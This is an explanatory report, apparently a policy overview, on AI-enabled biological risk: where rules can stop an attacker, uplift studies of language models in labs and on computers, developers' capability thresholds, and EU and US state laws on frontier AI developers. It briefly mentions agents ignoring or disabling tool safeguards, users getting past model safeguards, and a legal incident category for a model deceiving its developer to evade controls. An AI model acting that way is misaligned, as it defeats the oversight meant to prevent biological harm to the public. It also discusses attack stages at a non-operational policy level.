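# Regulatory gaps for AI-enabled biological risks and the role of national AI safety institutes

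## How AI could contribute to biological harm, and where rules can act

AI-enabled biological risk is the possibility that an AI system helps someone cause an outbreak of disease, on purpose or by accident. Biosecurity is the older field concerned with stopping people from creating, acquiring or releasing harmful biological agents without authority, while biosafety deals with accidents in legitimate research. AI systems can now give advice on laboratory work and propose new biological sequences. Most people who use them for these tasks are in medicine or basic science, but some of the same help could be useful to an attacker. Governments have rules that might stop an attacker at several points between the first idea and the outbreak, and a regulatory gap is a point where those rules fail to cover someone.

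Worry about biological attacks is decades older than AI. Several states ran biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned them. Small groups and individuals have also attempted attacks. A cult in the United States poisoned people in 1984, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax went through the American post. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, writes that most such attempts failed because pathogens are hard to acquire, grow, produce in quantity and turn into weapons. This difficulty has protected the public without legislation, and AI increases the risk to the extent that it makes these steps easier.

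### Two kinds of AI

General-purpose AI models, such as the familiar language models behind chatbots, can do many kinds of tasks. A biology student might ask a chatbot why an experiment failed or have it explain a difficult paper in plain language. The same models also power agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software.

A biological AI model is narrower and is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Researchers use it to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. DeepMind has put more than 200 million of these predictions in an open database, which speeds up the search for drugs. Other models generate sequences that do not occur in nature.

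Researchers distinguish chatbots from biological AI models partly because they would help different people. Batalis compared the two in *AI and Biorisk*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University. A chatbot would mostly help a novice, by explaining technical language and bringing together scattered sources. An expert can already do that and gains more from a biological AI model, which can narrow a long list of candidate designs before lab work begins. A novice would struggle to choose the right biological AI model, set it up and judge its output, though this last point is now dated because Batalis was describing the tools of autumn 2023.

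The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, divides harms into similar types. AI may lower the barriers to existing biological capabilities, and it may raise the ceiling on what even a skilled group could make. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, lower barriers mostly raise the probability, because more people could try, while a higher ceiling mostly raises the severity. Steph Guerra, a biologist at the research organisation RAND (2026), also lists the concern that AI might help someone get around the controls on biological materials.

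The evidence on how far any of this has happened is still at an early stage. At the end of 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the existing studies of both kinds of AI as nascent and often speculative. Studies usually measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) conclude in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that the trials so far show uplift, mainly in digital tasks and much less in physical ones.

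The two kinds of AI also need different safeguards. A developer can train a chatbot to decline dangerous requests, which can work because users have to say in words what they want. Most biological AI models take in sequences or structures and return more of the same, so the user states no purpose that the model could refuse. As Chan and colleagues explain, safeguards for these models have to come from the choice of training data, decisions about who gets access, and checks on the output. Most of these depend on the developer keeping control. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, can no longer monitor how people use it or withdraw it from someone who misuses it.

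AI agents are blurring the line between chatbots and biological AI models. In 2023, Batalis thought beginners could use biological models if a chatbot could take a request in plain language, choose and run the right model, and translate the results back. She judged the chatbots of the time too immature to do this. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum could cite a RAND evaluation in which agents managed the first steps, selecting and operating several biological tools. The Forum also warns in its brief that safeguards inside a single tool will probably not be enough, since an agent may ignore or disable them. This is awkward for regulators because two models can each pass a test separately and still do something together that neither test covered.

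### From an intention to an outbreak

A deliberate attack would go through some version of five stages. For each stage, the table lists how AI might help the attacker and which party a government can regulate.

| Stage | What it involves | Where AI might help | Who can be made responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choosing an aim and learning what it would take | General-purpose AI models explain, search and plan | The AI developer |
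| Design | Settling on a known agent or altering one | Biological AI models predict and generate sequences | The developer or distributor of the specialised model |
| Obtaining material | Getting DNA, organisms and equipment | Redesigned sequences can be harder for a supplier to recognise | The DNA supplier |
| Laboratory work | Turning a design or a sample into a working agent | Models troubleshoot; automated laboratories carry out instructions | The laboratory, and whoever funds it |
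| Release | Exposing people | Outside the reach of the four parties above | Public-health agencies, which detect and respond |

A government can require AI developers to test for dangerous capabilities before release, maintain safeguards afterwards and report when something goes wrong. For specialised models, it can regulate the training data, the terms of access and whether the parameters are published. It can also require laboratories to register, submit risky experiments for review before they begin and meet containment standards.

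Researchers order synthetic DNA online from companies that make and ship it. In synthesis screening, the company checks the customer and the order before making or shipping the material. It checks the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. A design does no physical harm until somebody makes the molecule, so screening at this stage works the same way whichever AI model the customer used, if any. Supplier screening does not cover benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA or RNA inside the user's own laboratory. No outside company sees the order, so the rule has to reach the manufacturer of the machine.

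Few real cases would go through every stage in order. Somebody who already holds a natural pathogen does not need the design stage. An insider at a laboratory has passed its identity checks and may already have access to the material, which makes safeguards on AI models largely irrelevant. Because people can get around any one control, most specialists want several. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises nine measures that RAND proposed in August 2026.

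Views differ on where to start. The Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 experts together in Washington in June 2025, and several of them said governments could act soonest on measures outside the AI model, especially synthesis screening. This opinion comes from a single meeting, but it is plausible because a supplier can refuse to ship an order, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

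### Statutes, funding conditions, guidance and promises

Governments and companies have used four kinds of rules to address AI-enabled biological risks. They differ in whom they bind and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

A statute, which is a law passed by a legislature, binds everyone within its definitions, whether or not they take public money, and can carry penalties. European Union legislation requires providers of general-purpose AI models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate the models and report incidents. The definitions still leave people out, and Chan and colleagues note that this law partly exempts openly released models.

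A funding condition binds only those who accept government money, and the government enforces it by withdrawing the money. It is quicker than a statute because an agency can often add it to grants without new legislation. The United States recently set such a condition for DNA orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit, says in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress would have to act to cover other buyers. Batalis had earlier objected in *AI and Biorisk* that conditions on research money can reduce accidents in publicly funded laboratories, but that a lone attacker is unlikely to seek government funding.

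Despite that strong objection, conditions on buyers can also change what sellers do. A DNA company that wants publicly funded customers has a reason to meet the standard those customers must follow, though the conditions put no pressure on a supplier that doesn't need them. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects a similar effect across borders, where American requirements for market access could spread screening abroad without a treaty.

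Guidance sets out what an authority recommends. For example, the US AI Safety Institute drafted guidelines for developers on managing the misuse of their models. Ignoring such guidance does not by itself break the law, but guidance matters more when a binding rule relies on it for details.

A voluntary commitment is a promise, usually by companies. DNA suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop safeguards, years before any government required them. The weakness of such commitments is that some companies stay outside them. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped to organise an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (June 2026). The letter says that many of the largest suppliers already screen and record orders, and its signatories, including several suppliers, want Congress to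 make all the others do so. A rule can thus move from one type of instrument to another over time, and Hopkins traces this shift in American screening policy from industry practice to executive and legislative action.

### Four kinds of gap

The word "gap" covers several different failures. Four are worth keeping apart, each with an example:

- No rule exists. Many DNA suppliers, particularly in low- and middle-income countries, have no explicit duty to screen, according to Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.
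- The rule is late. A US screening standard was to start judging DNA by its function on 13 October 2026, and on 2 October the guidance that suppliers needed had still not appeared, as Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, reported.
- Responsibility falls between regulators. Biosecurity law deals with pathogens and physical materials while AI law is new, so it is unclear which US department should oversee an AI system that can design DNA, a case that Chaudhry raises in the Federation of American Scientists report.
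- Nobody can check or enforce the rule. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no verification protocol, as Chan and colleagues point out.

These kinds of gap need very different remedies. A new statute would cover suppliers that have no duty today, but it would not help enforce a ban that inspectors cannot verify. A gap can also move from one category to another. If a government banned the use of a certain open-weight model for dangerous work, there would be no practical way to see what people do with copies on their own computers, even if the ban came in time and one ministry were responsible for it.

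Checking was a particular problem for AI because governments had little capacity to test models themselves. From late 2023 they began to create national AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure their risks. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. Governments set these bodies up mostly to test models, not to regulate the companies that make them. Testing needed to be faster. At the Washington meeting of June 2025, one participant remarked that the research then shaping policy had been published in 2024 and used models from 2022.

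### Does AI distract from the older gaps?

Some biosecurity specialists doubt that AI is the right place to begin. In *AI and Biorisk*, written for CSET, Batalis argues that people can already cause biological harm without AI, and that focusing only on AI may draw effort away from basic weaknesses in oversight. Beginners can find the underlying science in school courses, student competitions and online videos, and trained scientists can work from the published literature. Beginners mainly lack practical laboratory skills, which a chatbot's explanations do not supply. *Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024) repeated the main point a year later.

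Batalis's complaint was partly about the rules for gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities. American policy at the time did not clearly define which experiments were too risky, so laboratories found it hard to apply. A better definition would cover a dangerous experiment whether the idea came from a person or an AI model. The US government rewrote the policy in July 2026, and it now prohibits federal support for a defined class of dangerous work. The new policy is still a funding condition, so it has the limits Batalis described.

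One reply is that the gaps are old but AI makes them more harmful. The signatories of the June 2026 letter concede that the evidence on present-day threats is "genuinely mixed". They argue from the trend, noting that AI systems now outperform specialist virologists on questions about laboratory procedure and that the lack of knowledge that used to stop attackers may become less of a barrier. A letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) connects this to suppliers that may not screen customers thoroughly or keep records of past orders. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise predicts that barriers already falling will fall faster.

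Suppose, for illustration, that weak screening lets through one in twenty dangerous orders from people who could use the material. If AI doubles the number of such people and changes nothing else, twice as many dangerous orders get through, even though the screening is no worse. The same reasoning applies at the border. US agents can seize suspect biological material but have no standard protocol for identifying it, and Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* describes this weakness as more serious now that AI can help with design.

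AI also changes the older screening gap in one respect. Screening has largely compared each order with known dangerous sequences. Biological AI models can produce sequences that look unfamiliar but may keep a harmful function, so the American standard is moving toward screening by function instead of resemblance. The complaint that AI distracts from older safeguards has little force here, since repairing screening means dealing with AI.

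The two sides are closer than they sound. Batalis objects to an exclusive focus on AI and recommends layered safeguards, such as DNA screening. The June 2026 letter states that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI. AI has also not obviously drawn attention away from DNA orders. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 included a screening requirement for federally funded research, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed the 2026 letter. They had an interest in doing so, because the letter asks for duties on companies that sell DNA and the machines that make it, but none on AI developers. The sides disagree over how much effort should go into rules for AI models themselves, which depends on how much the models help someone who still has to do the laboratory work.

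## How much current AI systems help

The largest test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had very little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading general-purpose AI models of the time, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet alone. Both groups had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells.

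Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges, so the trial came close to measuring what the models could contribute without them. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

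The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people finished, so one more success in the AI group would have made the two rates nearly equal, and two more would have put that group ahead.

Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio (the completion rate with AI divided by the rate without it) of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% is the true rate for beginners who have only the internet, the interval implies a rate between about 1.6% and about 17% for beginners with AI. The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not enable most beginners to complete the sequence, and fairly good evidence that they did not triple the number who did, but it cannot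 rule out a doubling or a halving.

The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded. At that lower rate, they calculate that the trial had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The results for single tasks lean towards a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was slightly wider and statistically significant. The AI group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the people who reach a late step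 are the same ones who passed the early steps.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They did this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. The estimate also applies to a single task, whereas an attacker would have to succeed at all five.

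Between the second week and the eighth, participants in the AI group came to think that the models helped them less, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Participants who used the models heavily did no better at growing cells than those who used them lightly.

Participants in the trial also didn't have to acquire restricted material, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make an actual attempt harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

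### Wrong advice in the transcripts

One explanation for the result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something or watching it done. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND offered a different explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

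They concentrated on the DNA task. Before any bench work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and the right method for joining them, which can be done entirely on a computer. In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group had requested materials, and 56 of them had requested the right ones. Only 12, about one in five, went on to make the correct product at the bench. On those figures, poor hands-on skill looks like the main obstacle.

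According to the notebooks, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong, and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, 27 people used an incorrect combination, and four more had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of those 29 did, or 41%, about double the earlier figure.

The 41% is probably too high an estimate of what beginners can do with correct advice. The 29 who got through the planning may have been the more careful people, and as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can know whether the others would have failed at the bench anyway. But the reanalysis fits the original paper's finding that the AI group led at every one of the 22 steps except the final completion of this same DNA task. Hong and colleagues had also noticed that the models often supplied incorrect sequences and materials.

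Mistakes in advice are easier to remove than a lack of manual skill, which matters for policy. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found in older models, and are much less easily thrown off by badly written questions. They compared the quality of the advice, not how many beginners would succeed with it.

### Much larger gains on a computer

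Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices with models of the same generation and found a large effect. The eight problem sets could be done entirely on a computer, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. After adjustment for differences between people and questions, accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and over 17% with AI.

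The paper's headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, with a confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer in the two groups. The ratio of the two accuracies is smaller, at about 3.5, but still large.

On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, novices with AI scored 28%, novices without it 5%, and experts without it 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this does not show that a beginner with a chatbot can replace a virologist. On most of the tests, the best AI model alone outscored the novices using AI, which suggests that the novices often failed to use the models effectively or overruled good answers.

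The study has weaknesses of its own. Ten people without a science background took written and multiple-choice tests over two months, switching between working with and without AI, so the scores on those tests come from few people answering many questions each. Zhang and colleagues also report that almost 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They treat this as evidence that the safeguards hardly work, but the evidence is weaker than that because a participant who never mentions a safeguard may not have encountered one.

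AI did not help on every task. On a long virology design task, the group with AI scored 53% and the group without it 58%, a difference too small to mean much. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of AI's advantage. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer.

### Why the two studies disagree

Hong and colleagues suggest one reason why models that do very well on biology tests helped participants in their study so little. A test question already contains the relevant facts and is usually written by an expert in technical language, whereas a beginner in the lab with a dish of cells that looks wrong must work out what to ask. If the answer is mistaken, the beginner may not notice until an experiment fails days later.

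Another reason is that a large gain at one stage may add only a few percentage points to the chance of passing every stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner has a 40% chance of passing each of three stages. About 6% of beginners would then pass all three. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 60%, that figure rises only to about 10%. A computer-based test of that one stage would easily detect the improvement, but a laboratory trial with 150 people probably would not.

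Neither study fits well with the idea that AI helps with thinking but not with physical work. Much of the failure in the laboratory trial happened during planning, and there was no gain on the long design task, which involved no bench work. A task's length and how much of it people have to direct themselves may matter as much as whether it takes place in a laboratory.

### Models from 2026

No randomised laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models appears to have come out yet. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described such studies as something for the future.

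The available evidence instead comes from tests of the models by themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a preprint from the company Gamow Labs, tested AI agents on the records of 20 real projects in drug discovery and genomics. Each record stopped where the scientists had to choose their next experiment, and the agents had to make that choice. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom picked the right next one, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the necessary knowledge. The criteria were based on what the laboratory actually decided, so an agent could lose marks for a different but reasonable choice. Even so, the result suggests that the newest models give uneven help to somebody who doesn't know what to ask.

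Developers make stronger claims about risk. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document describing the tests run before the model's release, Anthropic uses two levels of chemical and biological capability, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. The company treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It judges that the model has not reached CB-2, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also says that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

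Treating a model as having a capability does not show that it has it. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic, which described the stronger protections it put on Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as "precautionary and provisional". A company that cannot rule out a danger is right to act early, but its decision is not a measurement of uplift. Opus 4 was one of the models available in the laboratory trial that found no significant effect.

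The definition of the higher level has also changed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the level used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers with novel weapons. In a later risk report, Anthropic redefined it as AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise, and said that its models may give attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new definition. The old wording was vague, and there may be good reasons for replacing it. But a model below the new threshold might have crossed the old one, so the two findings do not show that the risk has stayed the same.

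Outsiders have checked only some of this. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on automated AI research, which does not cover biology. SecureBio helped develop several automated tests that Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview, according to a profile of the organisation, *SecureBio*. This brought in expertise from outside the company, but SecureBio is not the ideal judge of whether tests it helped write measure the danger.

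For a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, a group of outside reviewers called MCNAIR criticized the biological finding itself. The group urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and conduct independent risk assessments. As far as the reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated CB-2 test since May 2026. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the risk reports but has not done so.

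Evidence of actual misuse is even harder to interpret. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes a 154-page report from September 2026. The report includes cases in which, in the newspaper's words, scientific researchers used Anthropic's models "to develop biological weapons". That phrase could cover anything from a few worrying questions to a finished agent. Such cases can show that some people try, but showing uplift also requires some idea of what the same people would have achieved using other resources.

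### Biological AI models

The studies so far concern general-purpose AI models. For biological AI models, the best-known demonstration is work at Stanford University on viruses that infect bacteria. It shows that a generative model can propose a whole viral genome, a much bigger design problem than a single protein. Forkast, a trade publication, links this work to Evo 2, which it describes as an open-weight model. It also reports that researchers at Johns Hopkins University responded in *Science* with a warning about biosafety and biosecurity.

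The work shows what trained scientists can do with a specialised model and a laboratory. It does not show that a beginner could repeat it, or that the same approach would work for viruses that infect people. It is therefore relevant to the upper limit of what skilled groups could make, whereas both novice studies are about the barriers beginners face.

An agent could connect the two by running the specialised model for someone who lacks the training. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026), the RAND evaluation that the Frontier Model Forum cited, tested agents built on seven language models. Many scored around 80% when they had to name a suitable tool for a stated function. All of them did worse when they had to work out the function from a realistic research scenario.

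The agents could also operate two biological AI models, but most did so inconsistently, and many of their failures came from mishandling data. Giving them more biological detail did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues kept these tasks simple, and nobody made or tested the results in a laboratory. Developers' safeguards had some effect, since models with unpublished parameters often refused the riskier requests.

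### What remains disputed

The reanalysis still gives some support to the view that laboratory skill is the main barrier, since 17 of the 29 participants who had the right materials and method failed. The cell-growing task is evidence against that view. Specialists had expected beginners to find it hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it with no AI and no teacher. Skill is clearly a barrier in some tasks, but specialists have not been good at predicting which ones. A trial that gave beginners correct advice from the start would show how much difficulty remains.

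There is a similar argument about benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They are quick to run and can show a change in capability within days of a model's release, but they leave out most of what went wrong in the laboratory trial, such as people asking poor questions or trusting bad answers. Newer benchmarks try to come closer to ordinary research. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for scientific papers can hide the ambiguity scientists face every day. Reading messy data well still doesn't show that a model can help a novice, so a high score is a poor substitute for a trial with people, though it is a good reason to run one.

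However, trials are slow. The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, but its results appeared in February 2026 and the analysis of its transcripts in November. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. He thinks later trials could be faster, and compares the cost with that of leading biology benchmarks. One of these cost $2.9 million, which suggests that money is a smaller obstacle than time.

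How far a result goes out of date in a year is uncertain. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 published findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They class 44% of the findings as expired and another 34% as weakened. Most of the expired findings described errors that newer models no longer make, such as inventing citations, and the wrong advice about DNA looks like an error of the same kind. These tests don't show whether beginners have become any better at hands-on lab work since 2025, and findings about that work may stay valid for much longer.

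## Rules for developers of general-purpose AI models

The main laws on general-purpose AI models require developers to examine their own models, publish how they intend to handle the dangers, and report when something goes wrong. Given how uncertain the evidence is, these laws do not set a limit on a model's biological capability. Which companies a law covers usually depends on a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and some laws add a revenue test. Each law also specifies what a company must assess and disclose, who checks, and the penalty for failing to comply.

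### Company policies that became law

The leading developers wrote safety policies before any law required them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. All three work in roughly the same way. The company defines a dangerous level of capability, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, tests new models for it, and promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches it. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are levels of this kind. As long as such a policy is purely voluntary, the company can rewrite it at any time and no regulator can enforce it.

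California's legislature started from these policies when it passed SB 53 in 2025. In the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already publish safety frameworks, but said that some developers' reporting is inconsistent and insufficient. It therefore made the framework compulsory for the largest companies but let them decide most of its contents. New York and Illinois later copied much of the wording.

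### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest compute threshold and the strongest enforcement of the major laws. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

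The act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market, for example through harm to public health or public security. The definition does not name biological weapons, but a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, lists lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to consider.

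Since August 2025, companies that provide these models have had to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The act's partial exemption for openly released models does not cover models with systemic risk.

The details of how to test for biological risk are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not in the act's articles. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show another way that it meets the act's requirements. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

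The code's safety chapter lists four risks that signatories must always assess. One is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, including by lowering barriers for malicious actors or increasing the harm they could do. For each risk, the company defines measurable tiers and explains why it considers them appropriate. It then evaluates the model, allows a safety margin and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Signatories commit not to release a model until its risks are acceptable. They must normally also use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find qualified ones.

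The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026 and exercises them through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall it. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The powers are so new that it is hard to predict how readily the Commission will use them.

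### California

SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

The law defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms. The first is a model giving "expert-level assistance" to someone who makes or releases a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

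The definition excludes information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form". This resembles the internet baseline in uplift studies, but could be hard to apply. Most facts a beginner needs are already published, and a good model helps by picking out the relevant ones and correcting mistakes. A developer could argue that the exclusion covers such help. The state could answer that the exclusion covers only information, whereas the definition concerns assistance.

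A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it uses outside assessors. It must follow the framework and review it every year. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

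Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In most cases an incident requires actual harm, such as death or injury after someone steals a model's parameters. No harm is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

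Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation and applies only to large developers. A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations but earns less than $500 million does not have to write a framework. It must still publish basic facts about the model and report incidents, but the civil penalty does not apply if it fails to do so.

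SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. If they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, they can tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Such reports are one of the few ways California can learn of a danger that the company has not disclosed.

### New York and Illinois

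New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law. The legislature first passed a tougher version, which barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment removed this ban. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been. The maximum is now $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The amendment also adopted California's revenue test.

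Even so, New York's law is stricter than California's in several ways. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office, funded by the large developers, within the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. That office can write regulations and consider further reporting requirements, so the scheme could become more demanding without a new statute. However, the bill has no section protecting employees who report a danger.

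Illinois followed with SB 315, which passed the House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker, who signed it on 6 July 2026, said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation", the Springfield Business Journal reported. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is officially titled, has the same definition of catastrophic risk, 72-hour limit and maximum penalties as New York's. It takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins in January 2028.

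New York and Illinois both prohibit large developers from developing, releasing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, with no information about what the model can do. A company that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

### Who checks the developers

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring independent audits of these developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, describes it as the first state to do so. From January 2028, each large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency. The auditor and the company must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the result.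 The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies.

The auditor then writes a report that covers any material departures from the rules, the company's internal controls and the audit's methods. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. State officials are also entitled only to a copy "with redactions", so the only outsider with a right to see everything is the auditor, which the developer selects and pays. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but Illinois has less experience to draw on because hardly anyone audits AI developers yet.

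California considered a similar rule. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version of SB 53 that required yearly audits from 2030, a date meant to give the new trade time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement, and a developer need only describe how it uses third parties. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that address the supply of auditors:

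- SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows "independent verification organizations" to assess AI models. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.
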